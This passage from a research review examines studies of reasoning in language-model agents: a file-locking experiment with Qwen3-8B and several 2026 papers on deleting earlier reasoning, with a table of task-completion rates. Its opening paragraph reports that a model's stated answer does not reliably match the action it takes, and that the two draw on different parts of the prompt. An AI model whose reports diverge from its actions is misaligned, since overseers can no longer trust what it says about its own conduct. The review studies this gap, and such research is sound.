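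The model's answer about a lock doesn't reliably show what it will act on. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers scored 0.99 (0.5 is guessing) when the last written value was still correct. After an odd number of toggles, they scored 0.28 because the model favored the old value. Reasoning raised that score to 0.77. The answer and the action also depended on different parts of the prompt. When the researchers copied activations from one version of a prompt to the other, activations at the question influenced the answer most, while activations in the earlier record influenced the action most.

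### Larger models and less artificial tasks

No other team appears to have replicated the file-locking experiments. Both main models are small and come from one developer, and the task is artificial. The comparison between reasoning and no reasoning also doesn't hold the amount of computation fixed. In further runs with Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, reasoning lowered the violation rate at every size. The drop was 11.5 points for the largest model and 20.5 for Qwen3-8B, so larger models may gain less on a task this easy.

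In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how keeping earlier reasoning affects models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their agents carried out series of user requests by calling tools. The researchers deleted all reasoning from before the latest request but kept the earlier calls and results, and the models continued to reason. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

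| Model | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 |

The Qwen3 results agree with those of Mouseli and Moayedi, but the first two rows show that the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Li and colleagues suggest that some models rely on their old reasoning for continuity and lose track of the task without it. In one example, Baichuan-M2-32B makes a single call and stops. The model may also have reacted to the unfamiliar format, or stopped reasoning as the ScienceWorld agent did. Deleting the old reasoning isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

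The evidence is mixed even for Qwen3. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping old reasoning improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by roughly 3% to 5% on the same benchmark. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) finds that keeping old reasoning in open-ended conversations lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average scores in three of four settings and raised them in the fourth.

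In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on longer tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. Deleting all earlier reasoning raised its average score on 80 tasks from 62.7 to 71.8. But randomly deleting 5% of the tokens in the reasoning also raised it, to 68.0, so the run without deletions may have had an unusually low score.

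Wang and colleagues' tests from fixed points in a task are more informative. The agent scored 0.872 with either all its earlier reasoning or only the latest piece, and 0.675 with none. But once the agent had written the relevant code to a file, deleting its reasoning made no difference. They conclude that old reasoning matters most while it is the only place a result is recorded. In the eight-turn file-locking task, the record always contained everything needed to work out the locks, which may be why keeping the reasoning added so little.
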